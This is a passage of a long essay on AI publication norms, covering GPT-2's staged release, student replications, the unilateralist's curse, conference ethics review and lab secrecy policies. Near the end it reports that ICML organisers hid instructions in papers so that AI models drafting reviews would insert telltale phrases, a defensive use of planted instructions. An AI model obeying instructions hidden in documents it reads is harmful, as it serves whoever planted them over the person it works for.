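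The charge of publicity-seeking is harder to settle. OpenAI ended its account of the release strategy by mentioning that it was hiring. But in the same announcement it admitted that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that even on familiar subjects only about half of its samples were reasonable. A lab interested only in publicity would probably have left out these flaws.

The law professor Rebecca Crootof thought a norm could survive this suspicion. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), she conceded that labs might use safety as a pretext for self-interested secrecy. She proposed that they explain what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that colleagues can publicly criticise weak excuses. That works only if outsiders can check the explanation, which again raises EFF's point about access.

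OpenAI had defenders too. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* responded to the popular comparison with Photoshop, which had also made fakery easier without much disaster. It argued that faking had never been so easy and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

### Four releases in nine months

In May OpenAI announced what it called a staged release of GPT-2, which MIT Technology Review reported as a revision of the lab's February position. OpenAI would release a larger version, watch what people did with it, and then decide about the next.

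| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | What OpenAI added |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A model contract for labs that want to share unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's writing |

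(OpenAI at first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million, and some accounts still use those figures.)

At each step, OpenAI considered how easily people could generate coherent text with the next model, how soon someone else was likely to publish an equivalent, and what evidence of misuse had emerged. It also gave selected research institutions early access to the larger versions, which partly addressed EFF's criticism.

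Staged release depends on the smaller models giving some warning about the larger ones. If spammers had taken up the 355-million-parameter version, OpenAI could have stopped there. The method would fail if the small versions were too poor to be worth misusing and the next one was suddenly good enough. Researchers at Cornell University looked for such a jump by asking people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing on a scale up to 10. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

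The partners' other findings were less comforting. In an earlier Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked some of the better GPT-2 samples. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on the writings of white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists, and got it to produce propaganda for all four.

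Detecting the model's output also proved difficult. OpenAI estimated in August that a practical detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. The detector it released in November caught about 95% of the full model's text. If a detector were right 95% of the time on both human and machine writing, and 100 out of 10,000 posts were machine-written, it would catch 95 of those and wrongly flag 495 human-written ones.

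OpenAI meanwhile monitored online forums for people planning to misuse GPT-2. It described the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), whose first author, Irene Solaiman, later drew up the six-level scale of release. OpenAI found people discussing misuse, but no sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. The people discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI thought that press coverage of its announcement had given them the idea, and by May they were already losing interest.

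In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the full model. It admitted that it could not see every threat, and a government running a disinformation campaign would have been unlikely to discuss it on a public forum. The lab judged staged release worth repeating. But the lack of visible misuse is consistent both with the delay having worked and with GPT-2 never having been dangerous. The second explanation looks more likely, because misuse did not noticeably increase after OpenAI released the smaller versions.

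### Labs that followed OpenAI's example

Crootof called OpenAI a "norm entrepreneur", meaning someone who tries to establish a new norm, and several groups followed its example. In May 2019 Hugging Face, then a small company making chatbots, published a demonstration based on GPT-2. The company described how people could misuse such a system and kept its largest version private. The same month, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced GROVER, a model they had built to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. They held back the large versions, partly because OpenAI's argument had persuaded them.

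AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator that summer because, it said, this was "equivalent in size to the publicly released versions of Grover and GPT-2". AI21 took its limit from what the other labs were doing, which is close to what Bicchieri means by an empirical expectation. The limit would therefore move as soon as one of those labs released something bigger.

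In September the software company Salesforce published all of CTRL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-2. The team had consulted outside experts about misuse beforehand and included a code of conduct with the model's files. It had followed OpenAI's practice of deliberating before release but reached the opposite decision. In October Google released T5, a language model with up to 11 billion parameters, more than seven times as many as the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI was still withholding.

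Three of CTRL's creators, Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019), doubted in *Pretrained AI Models* that the developers of such models could regulate themselves at all. They blamed the way the field measures progress. AI researchers compete on shared tests with public rankings, and when models beat one test, somebody introduces a harder one, so they all chase the same goal and can see who is ahead. In their view, this gives AI researchers more momentum than the pioneers of recombinant DNA had, since those biologists wanted many different things from the technique.

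They also noted that OpenAI had given up little. Berg and his colleagues had stopped doing certain experiments, while OpenAI kept training larger models and withheld only one product of the work. By announcing what GPT-2 could do, OpenAI had also told everyone else that such a model was possible. Varshney and colleagues thought that knowing this often encourages imitation more than a detailed description does. Szilard had worried about revealing the same kind of clue in 1939.

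By August more than five groups had told OpenAI privately that they had replicated GPT-2. None had yet published a full-size copy, and OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". It was difficult partly because OpenAI often did not know whom to contact at another organisation, and because the conversations required people to talk candidly about systems their employers regarded as secret.

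### Two student replications

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, announced online that he had replicated the 1.5-billion-parameter model and would release it on 1 July. He had not contacted OpenAI first. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and between €600 and €800 on cloud services. The full cost was higher, because Google had lent him the specialised machines under a scheme that gave researchers free computing. He was surprised at how few questions Google asked him.

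Leahy explained in an essay of about 11,000 words why he thought OpenAI was wrong about the danger, and asked readers to change his mind. Three OpenAI employees, including Jack Clark, its policy director, and Alec Radford, who had led the work on GPT-2, talked to him for an hour. He liked them and learned that they had debated the decision much more than the announcement suggested, but he still intended to release his model.

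Leahy changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI. Shlegeris persuaded him that the decision "isn't just about GPT2". The argument was that someone would someday build a truly dangerous system, and researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before then. Nobody would delay a release if they expected to be ridiculed for it or expected a rival to publish first. Six days after his first essay, Leahy published another announcing that he would keep the model private, though he still stood by most of what he had said about GPT-2 itself.

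Leahy's copy of GPT-2 mattered less than people had expected because it did not work properly. It wrote worse than the smallest version of GPT-2, which anyone could already download. Leahy never found the fault, according to his notes on the code on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. He agreed with a critic that withholding such a weak model was largely symbolic, and he released it after OpenAI released the original.

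So the student gave up little, and OpenAI's attention may have flattered him, as some commenters said. Still, an argument about norms changed his mind, which an hour with OpenAI had not done. That is unusual evidence that a norm can influence somebody who rejects the particular judgment behind it.

On 20 August OpenAI remarked that nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released one called OpenGPT-2. They had adapted GROVER's published code and trained the model with about $50,000 of free computing from Google. It did about as well as GPT-2 on most of the tests they ran. They argued that plenty of other people could do the same, and that researchers needed such models to learn how to detect fake text.

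OpenAI kept to its timetable and withheld the full GPT-2 for another two and a half months. Anyone could download the Brown copy during that time, so the delay no longer kept the capability from people. In November, OpenAI explained that it had wanted to give the field an example of a staged release carried through to the end.

The students' dataset remained in use after the dispute. Because OpenAI had not published its training data, the students had collected similar pages from links on Reddit and published them as OpenWebText. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported about 1.2 million downloads in February 2023, and Gokaslan thought the dataset had become so popular because OpenAI never released its own. Facebook used it to help train a model called RoBERTa. OpenAI then built its GPT-2 detector, its main defence against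 misuse, on RoBERTa, so the detector relied partly on data collected by students who had defied the lab.

### The unilateralist's curse

OpenAI, Leahy and several other groups held back, but one group's release was enough to put a full-size model on the internet. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this kind of situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagined several well-meaning actors, any one of whom can take a step that affects everybody. Each estimates whether the step would do more good than harm, and the step happens if even one of them thinks it worthwhile. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is likely to be too optimistic.

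The arithmetic takes only a few lines. Suppose that releasing a model would in fact do more harm than good. Each of *n* groups could release it, and each estimates the harm with some random error. Occasionally a group errs so far on the hopeful side that the harm looks like a benefit, and it releases. Let *p* be the chance of that for any one group. A group then holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If the groups decide independently, the chance that they all hold back is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one releases is what remains:

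1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance that any one group releases | 1 group | 5 groups | 10 groups | 50 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 1% | 2% | 10% |

A group with a *p* of 5% is fairly careful, since it would make the right decision 19 times out of 20. But with fifty such groups, the chance that at least one releases the model is about 92%. To keep that chance under 10%, (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ has to be more than 0.9, so *p* has to be below about 0.21%. This means each group could make the mistake only about once in 475 such decisions.

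The number of groups able to train such a model also rises as computing gets cheaper. Willison (2026) quoted a calculation by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. By January 2026, Karpathy could spend $73 and about three hours training a model that scored higher than GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. A lab that withholds a model therefore relies at first on the restraint of a few well-equipped rivals, and a few years later on that of anyone who can pay for a few hours of computing.

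#### What independence leaves out

The formula assumes that each group decides independently. Real groups read the same papers, talk to one another and watch what the others do, so they tend to make similar decisions. If fifty groups always decided alike, the chance of release would be 5%, the same as for one group, and all fifty would make the same mistakes.

A norm can lower *p*, because a group that thinks release is worthwhile may still hold back out of respect for its colleagues or fear of their disapproval. It can also make the groups' decisions interdependent, because each group's choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

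Suppose, for illustration, that a norm has an 80% chance of taking hold among fifty groups. Each group has a 0.2% chance of releasing if the norm takes hold and a 24.2% chance if it fails. A group's overall chance of releasing is still 5%, but the chance that at least one group releases falls from 92% to about 28%. Most of that remaining risk, about 20 points, comes from the cases where the norm fails. The other 8 points come from mistakes by single groups where it holds.

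This helps only if the norm reaches all fifty groups. If 49 follow it perfectly but the last has never heard of it or rejects it, and has an even chance of releasing, the overall chance of release is still 50%. Joliot-Curie in 1939 and Gokaslan and Cohen in 2019 were in the position of that last group.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggested several ways for a would-be unilateralist to make better decisions. Those deciding whether to act can pool their information first, or defer to the group's judgment. Someone who can't consult the others can still reason that acting matters only if nobody else has acted, which suggests that the others are less optimistic and may have good reason to be. Leahy more or less followed this advice. He published his reasons, listened to objections for a week, and then gave way on a question where he still thought he was right.

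Pooling estimates can help a great deal in theory. Suppose the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve and each of ten groups has a 5% chance of mistaking the harm for a benefit. If each group acts on its own estimate, the chance that at least one releases is 40%. If they average their estimates and all act on the result, the chance falls to about one in ten million. Real groups' errors are not this independent, and averaging won't correct a mistake they share, but even a small part of that improvement would be worth having.

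The curse applies only where the step is harmful. If release would do good, having many groups free to act makes that good more likely, and deferring to the majority may prevent it. GPT-2 may well have been such a case. Nobody has tied serious harm to the two Brown students' release, and thousands of researchers found their data useful. But a group that wrongly believed a dangerous model to be harmless would have been just as confident as the students, and the field's customs would not have stopped it either.

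### Why EleutherAI released larger models

In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and sold access to it without releasing the weights. That July Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, and set out to build an open equivalent. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 038* introduced Leahy as one of EleutherAI's principals, with a day job at the AI company Aleph Alpha. EleutherAI released models with up to 2.7 billion parameters in March 2021, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J that June, and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. Google's scheme for lending computers to researchers, which had supported Leahy's first attempt, also supported the earlier of these models.

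Leahy, the student who had withheld a weak copy of GPT-2 to support a norm, was now helping to release much better models. He explained the collective's reasons in *Why Release a Large Language Model?* (2021), and its members expanded on them in a 2022 paper about GPT-NeoX-20B. They still worried about dangerous AI and thought that releasing models would make it easier to prevent.

Their main argument was that safety researchers need access to model weights. If future dangerous systems are likely to resemble today's language models, people need to study how these models work. Users of GPT-3's service could send it questions but couldn't examine its internal calculations or alter them to see what changed. Training a large model was too expensive for most universities and independent researchers, so nearly everyone who could do such work worked for a handful of companies.

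EleutherAI also argued that withholding would not keep the technology from the people most able to abuse it. OpenAI had published the method behind GPT-3, which was essentially a much larger GPT-2, and had shown that it worked, so governments and rich companies could build their own. Withholding the weights would mainly exclude people with little money, including most of those who wanted to make AI safer.

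The first argument has held up well. Academics soon used GPT-J for work that a question-and-answer service would not have allowed, such as finding where a model stores a fact and editing it. The second is true of governments but doesn't account for people who could never have trained a model but can easily adapt one. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, trained GPT-J further on posts from an abusive section of the forum 4chan. He then used bots to post its output there thousands of times.

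The argument that others could build the model anyway, which Gokaslan and Cohen had made in 2019, is also somewhat circular, because each group that acts on it makes it truer for the next. Leahy had accepted in 2019 that a norm of holding back required somebody to go first. But Salesforce, Google and the Brown students had all released full-size models within a few months of his decision to hold back, so by 2021 he had little reason to expect that enough others would do the same.

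EleutherAI's case for releasing models was easiest to make when they were well behind the best. GPT-NeoX-20B had about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3, which was by then almost two years old, so rich developers learned little from the release. The same reasoning would be much weaker for a model that only two or three companies could build.

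## Conferences and consortia try to write publication rules

OpenAI hoped that withholding GPT-2 would start a discussion about publication norms, and it did. In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, held a dinner at which AI researchers acted as the review panel of an imaginary company. The panel had to decide whether to publish an invention that people might misuse, such as a program that generates realistic video or one that finds security flaws in software.

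In *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley reported that the 20 researchers in their informal survey were divided. Some thought openness was still best in almost every case, some thought review before publication could be useful, and others wanted to share risky work only within trusted groups. But the researchers agreed that if the field restricted publication at all, every organisation should follow the same rules.

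### What researchers said they would accept

That autumn, 59% of the researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues supported a fairly modest form of pre-publication review. The questionnaire defined it as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publication whenever work has "some chance of adverse impacts". The lead and senior authors had to take part, and the discussion had to last at least an hour and be able to change a real decision, such as whether to publish part of the research. Respondents said whether machine learning institutions, including companies, governments and universities, should practise this, taking into account the time it would take researchers. Only 20% strongly agreed, and another 39% somewhat agreed.

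A researcher could agree with all of this and still publish everything, because the question didn't propose letting outsiders block publication. Support was higher among people who knew more about AI safety or wanted the field to prioritize it more.

The sample also overrepresented academics, who made up about 80% of respondents but 68% of a sample of non-respondents. This may matter less than it seems, because academics and company researchers gave similar answers about which parts of their work researchers should share.

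These answers are dated because the respondents gave them before GPT-3 existed, when many of today's researchers had not yet entered the field. The 2025 survey that found strong support for openness in peer review was about manuscripts and referees' reports, so it is weak evidence of what researchers now think about withholding a dangerous model.

### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

Partnership on AI went on consulting researchers for two years and drew up a list of ways in which careful people could lose out if they acted without coordination. One lab might delay a release to prepare defences while a competitor launched a similar system without any. A team might withhold dangerous training data and have its paper rejected by a conference that requires authors to publish their data. A talented young researcher might avoid employers that review risky work, because publishing everything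 is better for a career. The consortium also worried that a company might protect its trade secrets and call this responsibility, as the EFF had warned in 2019.

It also proposed a way to protect researchers' credit. Authors who delayed a paper could publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code computed from the text. The code reveals nothing about the paper, but anyone who later sees the paper can check that the two match. Galileo's anagram served the same purpose in 1610. Authors could also keep a log of accepted but delayed papers to show to employers. If Heesen is right that scientists share mainly to earn credit, this was a sensible problem to work on, but a hash only proves who was first and does not bring the citations and users that a released model does.

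In May 2021 the consortium published its conclusions. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations:

1. Researchers should state in their papers what is new, what might follow from it and how much computing they used.
2. They should make it normal to talk about these consequences with colleagues.
3. Research leaders should review risks early, while a project can still change.
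4. They should praise people who point out risks.
5. Conferences and journals should have referees judge how well authors discuss consequences.
6. They should set up a separate process to decide whether a paper is too risky to publish.

The fourth was meant to change incentives. Praise seems a small reward for drawing attention to a danger, since a researcher who does so may lose funding, have the paper rejected, or see a rival publish first during a long review.

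The fifth and sixth separate two easily confused jobs. A referee can judge whether authors have thought about misuse without deciding whether the world would be better off without the paper, and the consortium wanted different people to make that decision.

The consortium could only recommend these things. Conferences had more power because papers at the leading ones help researchers get jobs, tenure and grants. One conference had already begun to use this power.

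### The NeurIPS impact statement

NeurIPS is one of the two leading machine learning conferences. In 2020 it required every paper to include a broader impact section on the work's good and bad consequences for society. Researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the section was not applicable.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers that the conference accepted. The average statement was 169 words long. Half had 138 words or fewer, and the shortest was "Not applicable". Researchers effectively opted out in about 10% of papers. They did so in 25% of theory papers but 2% of papers on applications, so most of those who opted out probably had a reason.

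Authors wrote more about benefits than about harms. The average statement contained 4.6 words similar in meaning to "positive" and 3.6 similar in meaning to "negative". Words for strengths outnumbered words for limitations by about two to one. Counting words is a crude method, since an author can mention a negative consequence just to dismiss it. Still, one would expect this result when authors have to describe the dangers of their work to the people deciding whether to accept it. Ashurst and colleagues also saw little incentive for authors to put much effort into the statements.

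Some authors did take it seriously. Privacy, fairness, robustness and safety came up often, and a few papers investigated possible harms in detail. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3.

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after a year. After surveying authors and holding discussions, its organisers concluded that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. For 2021 they introduced a checklist on good research practice that included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could put the discussion anywhere in the paper. The question covered only negative impacts, whereas the old section had also covered benefits.

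### Ethics review and the papers it stopped

In 2020 NeurIPS also began sending some papers to ethics reviewers. Referees flag papers that worry them, specialists comment, and the conference's programme chairs make the final decision in serious cases. Computational Complexity (2021), a blog on theoretical computer science, quoted the chairs' account of the first year, and later chairs published their own.

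| Year | Papers flagged or reviewed | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 | Chairs rejected four and accepted seven on conditions |
| 2021 | 265 of 9,122 | Chairs rejected one and accepted eight on conditions |
| 2022 | 474 of 10,858 | Ethics chairs advised rejection or conditions for four dataset papers |
| 2023 | 502 of 13,321 | Chairs reported no rejections or conditions |

The 2020 figure is low partly because the conference reviewed only papers that had a good chance of acceptance. From 2021 it reviewed every flagged paper, because the organisers wanted to educate authors. Bengio, Raji and colleagues wrote in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (2021) that their goal was "not to police submissions, but instead to prompt reflection".

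The process was an unreliable way to catch dangerous work. In a 2021 experiment, the conference gave 882 papers to two separate committees. One flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one paper, so the flags weren't random, yet each committee missed most of what the other flagged. The specialists also disagreed in about a quarter of the cases where two of them reviewed the same paper, with one finding an ethical problem and the other finding none.

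Late in the process, the 2021 organisers searched all the submissions for keywords and found papers that no referee had flagged, on surveillance and on generating faces and voices. A more alarming paper might be easier to spot, but referees would still have to know what to look for.

None of the rejections is known to have been for dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues listed problems that were mostly about data and people, such as using photographs without consent, underpaying workers or training on datasets that their creators had withdrawn. Some flagged papers described text or image generators that could produce misinformation, but the specialists usually just asked for more discussion of such problems. They sometimes recommended restricting the distribution of code or data, which is about as close as the process came to a norm of restraint. The one paper rejected from the main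 programme in 2021 needed changes too large to finish before the deadline.

NAACL, a conference on language processing, had a similar experience that year. It reported that its referees sent 143 of 1,797 main-track papers to an ethics committee. The organisers let in six papers that they had conditionally accepted, and rejected one. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* concluded that a conference committee "is not the best group" to check whether work meets ethical standards. The organisers wanted most of the checking to happen before submission.

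In June 2020 a large group of researchers also put pressure on a publisher, Springer, with an open letter objecting to a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Springer replied that it had considered the paper but rejected it. The researchers objected to discrimination and bad science, and were not worried that the program was too capable.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), which ran two workshops with the Partnership on AI, recommended keeping a record of papers rejected for their risks, including their subfields and the authors' institutions. Such a record would make it much easier to tell whether a conference has ever refused a paper because of what a model could do.

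### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS still has its checklist, and since 2023 it has also had a Code of Ethics. Under the current code, published in the main track handbook of NeurIPS (2026), developers should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards that allow "controlled use", such as making users agree to a code of conduct. As Solaiman found with vetting, a promise like this does little once people have copies of the weights.

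Under the same code, authors should also provide enough information for others to reproduce their results, which may include their code, data or weights. They can provide a description instead and so satisfy both rules, but a detailed description would still help a well-funded rival. The conference has added a rule of restraint without removing the older rule of openness, and authors have to decide for themselves which takes priority.

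NeurIPS can withdraw a paper's published status, inform the authors' employers and bar people from future conferences, but in practice it is much gentler. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) described the review as "not a disciplinary or punitive process", with rejection reserved for rare, gross violations of the code. When it has rejected papers on these grounds, it has given the authors guidance and invited them to resubmit.

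ICML, the other leading conference, still requires an impact statement, but authors whose work raises only familiar issues may copy a stock sentence. It states that the work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encourages authors to think before using it, and points out that the sentence will be visible if somebody later flags the paper. Ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases. ICML's *Research Ethics* guidelines, adapted from the NeurIPS code, also require authors whose methods carry direct risks to make a reasonable effort to identify and discuss those risks.

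The stock sentence saves thousands of people from writing empty paragraphs, but it probably weakens the expectations that a norm depends on. Authors who read it in paper after paper will reasonably conclude that nobody expects more.

In March 2026, ICML took action against referees who had used AI to write reviews in breach of its rules. The organisers had hidden instructions in the papers that caused AI models to put telltale phrases in their reviews, according to Library Learning Space. That rule was clear and the evidence was easy to check. A rule against publishing work that is "too dangerous" would be much harder to apply, and the conferences have not tried to define which AI capabilities it would cover.

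### Releases that no conference reviews

A stricter rule would come too late for many papers, because ICML lets authors post their work online and give talks about it during review. Breit's committee had an easier task in 1940, because physicists then waited for a journal to print their papers.

Conferences have some influence over companies, because their researchers want to publish and must follow the rules to do so. In 2020, 39% of the papers that NeurIPS accepted had at least one author from industry, although only 6% came from industry alone. But the rules apply only to the paper, so NeurIPS could require OpenAI to discuss the dangers of GPT-3, and received the longest statement of the year, but had no say in who could use the model. A company can also post a model's weights without writing a paper.

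In May 2022 *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, by Liang, Bommasani and two colleagues at Stanford, proposed a body that would deal with the models themselves. The paper argued that developers of foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks, should stop setting their release policies independently. At the time EleutherAI and Meta favoured broad release, OpenAI offered the public only a service, and Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models. The Stanford group worried that a single developer could cause great harm by releasing something unsafe, and thought that developers were wasting effort by discovering the same hazards separately.

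The group did not say what the right release policy was. It proposed a review board that would decide cases one at a time, so that norms would emerge from the decisions:

1. A developer announces which models are available and what research on them it would most like to see.
2. A researcher sends in a short proposal, stating what access the work needs and how to manage the risks.
3. At least three members of the board review it, including the developer.
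4. The board recommends approving, rejecting or deferring the proposal.
5. The developer makes the final decision and, if it approves, gives the researcher access.

A developer could overrule the board, but the research community would know, so the only sanction was damage to the developer's reputation. The Stanford group accepted this because a board that excluded developers might have had little influence on them.

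The plan's best feature was that it offered an alternative to both secrecy and full release. A developer could give safety researchers access to the weights, as EleutherAI wanted, but on the developer's own computers, where it could monitor their work and end their access. If that had become routine, the case for open release would have been weaker.

But the board could only widen access to models that developers were holding back. Once a developer had posted its weights publicly, there would have been no access requests to review, and the proposal did not cover commercial products. The board would have helped cautious developers share more safely without restraining the reckless ones, who were the group's first reason for wanting norms.

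The conferences may have had more influence on companies indirectly. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, noted that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had started their own ethics reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. Unlike a conference, an employer can stop a project before anyone outside has seen it. But it also has commercial reasons to release some things and hide others, which the Partnership on AI had warned could distort an internal review in either direction.

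## Safety researchers who keep capabilities work private

Employers can keep research private without persuading the rest of the field, and several organisations that work on making advanced AI safe have done so. Many of their researchers believe that AI could one day kill everyone, which gives them a stronger reason for restraint than most people who publish at NeurIPS have. They also face the problem that safety research can show people how to make AI systems more capable.

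### MIRI's closed rooms

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, was already withholding most of its research when Buck Shlegeris, who worked there, talked Leahy out of releasing his copy of GPT-2. In November 2018, MIRI's executive director announced in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) that research there would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI could then choose whom to tell, for example the general public or only other safety groups that kept secrets.

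MIRI's researchers were trying to clear up basic confusions about ideas such as "optimization", so that people could eventually reason precisely about what a very capable AI would do. Soares could not predict what else a clearer idea might be good for, and he illustrated this with two examples from mathematics. In interval arithmetic, a computer keeps an upper and a lower bound for every number, which shows users how large the rounding errors might be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI would want to publish a safety idea like that as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of methods that can. A safety idea of this second kind might speed up dangerous AI years after MIRI published it. Since nobody could tell in advance which kind a new idea would be, Soares favoured delaying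 publication, possibly for a very long time.

He also thought secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided whole areas of thought because they would have to work out an idea's dangers before mentioning it to anyone. They reported thinking more freely in "closed" rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. These researchers already worried about leaks, so their reports don't show that secrecy would help others.

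Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit, to get useful criticism from outsiders and to raise money from donors who couldn't see the work. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting such a policy years earlier, and it could accept them now partly because it had more money. It was also giving up little commercially. Soares guessed that most outsiders would see no practical use in the research.

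In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (Axios, 2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said MIRI's experiment with secrecy would be useful because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences. The experiment generated very little of this data. Outsiders who never saw the research can't tell whether it was dangerous, or whether criticism might have saved some of it. At the end of 2020 MIRI announced that the research had largely failed, and by the time of its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* it was turning to policy and public outreach.

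### Conjecture's three levels

Leahy, who had withheld one model and then helped EleutherAI release several better ones, changed course again in 2022. He was now running Conjecture, a new AI safety company in London, which published its rules for keeping secrets in its *Internal Infohazard Policy*. An "infohazard" is information that can do harm, but Conjecture applied the word only to information that might speed up others' development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can.

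| Level | Who may know | What it takes to move to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Agreement of everyone on the project and the coordinator |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another safety organisation | Agreement of everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | |

As coordinator, Leahy knew about every secret and private project and decided on its level with the person leading it. Anyone could ask to start a project in secret, and he had to agree unless he could show that the matter was complicated. Conjecture had no precise test for what was dangerous, but it gave five examples. The first was code that trains AI systems faster, and the last was revealing that Conjecture was even interested in using a published technique for this purpose. Varshney and colleagues had made a similar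 point about OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2.

Conjecture kept its lists short because of the arithmetic behind the unilateralist's curse. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 21%. With five people, it is 77%.

Conjecture would dismiss anyone at the company who leaked on purpose, including its leaders. It could not dismiss people at other organisations, so it relied on the threat that "your reputation is forever tarnished". Conjecture thought this was enough for the moment because so few people worked on AI safety. The threat could deter a researcher who hoped to work with other safety groups, but hardly anyone else.

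Conjecture expected its secrecy rules to take an emotional toll on employees, most of whom socialised mostly with colleagues. It advised them not to brag to romantic partners. A reader from Lightcone, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, warned that outside advisers might take months to answer, and that Leahy would have nobody with whom he could discuss everything the company was doing. Another reader hoped for a progress report after six months but noted that Conjecture might struggle to write one without leaking something.

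*Don't share information exfohazardous on others' AI-risk*, a LessWrong post, proposed a similar rule for individuals: people who hear a secret that someone else considers dangerous to share should keep it, even if they think the danger is imaginary. This would directly remedy the unilateralist's curse, but it can only bind people who received the secret in confidence, not those who have the same idea independently.

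### Anthropic's first Claude

MIRI and Conjecture were small. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, built some of the most capable models in the world. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) it divided its research into three kinds:

- "Capabilities" research makes models better at tasks in general or cheaper to train.
- "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways of training models to be more helpful, honest and harmless.
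- "Alignment science" tests whether those methods work and tries to understand what models are doing.

Anthropic generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public)*, a LessWrong discussion of policies on withholding research, quotes a statement that Anthropic considered no research area automatically safe to publish. It weighed the expected safety benefit against the risk of acceleration case by case, and had a formal review for difficult cases. One participant observed that Anthropic had made less of its procedure public than Conjecture had, and it is hard to tell from these statements who inside the company was allowed to know about which research.

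Safety and capabilities research overlap. Anthropic counted reinforcement learning from human feedback as alignment work. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This makes a model less likely to be abusive, but also makes it a much better product. Anthropic acknowledged that safety researchers often argued about whether this was "really" safety research, and maintained that it was. A lab can therefore keep all its capabilities research private and still publish alignment work that its competitors want.

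Anthropic also held back a product. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November. Anthropic began to deploy Claude over the following months, explaining in March 2023 that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

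Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude may have cost it a lot of money, though nobody knows whether the 2022 version would have become as popular as ChatGPT did. OpenAI risked much less by delaying GPT-2 in 2019, when few people would have paid for it.

The reasoning behind the release is also sensible up to a point, since another model adds less danger if people can already use a similar one. But a lab that releases its model once a similar one is available lets its least cautious rival decide when that happens. AI21 Labs had left the decision to its rivals in much the same way in 2019.

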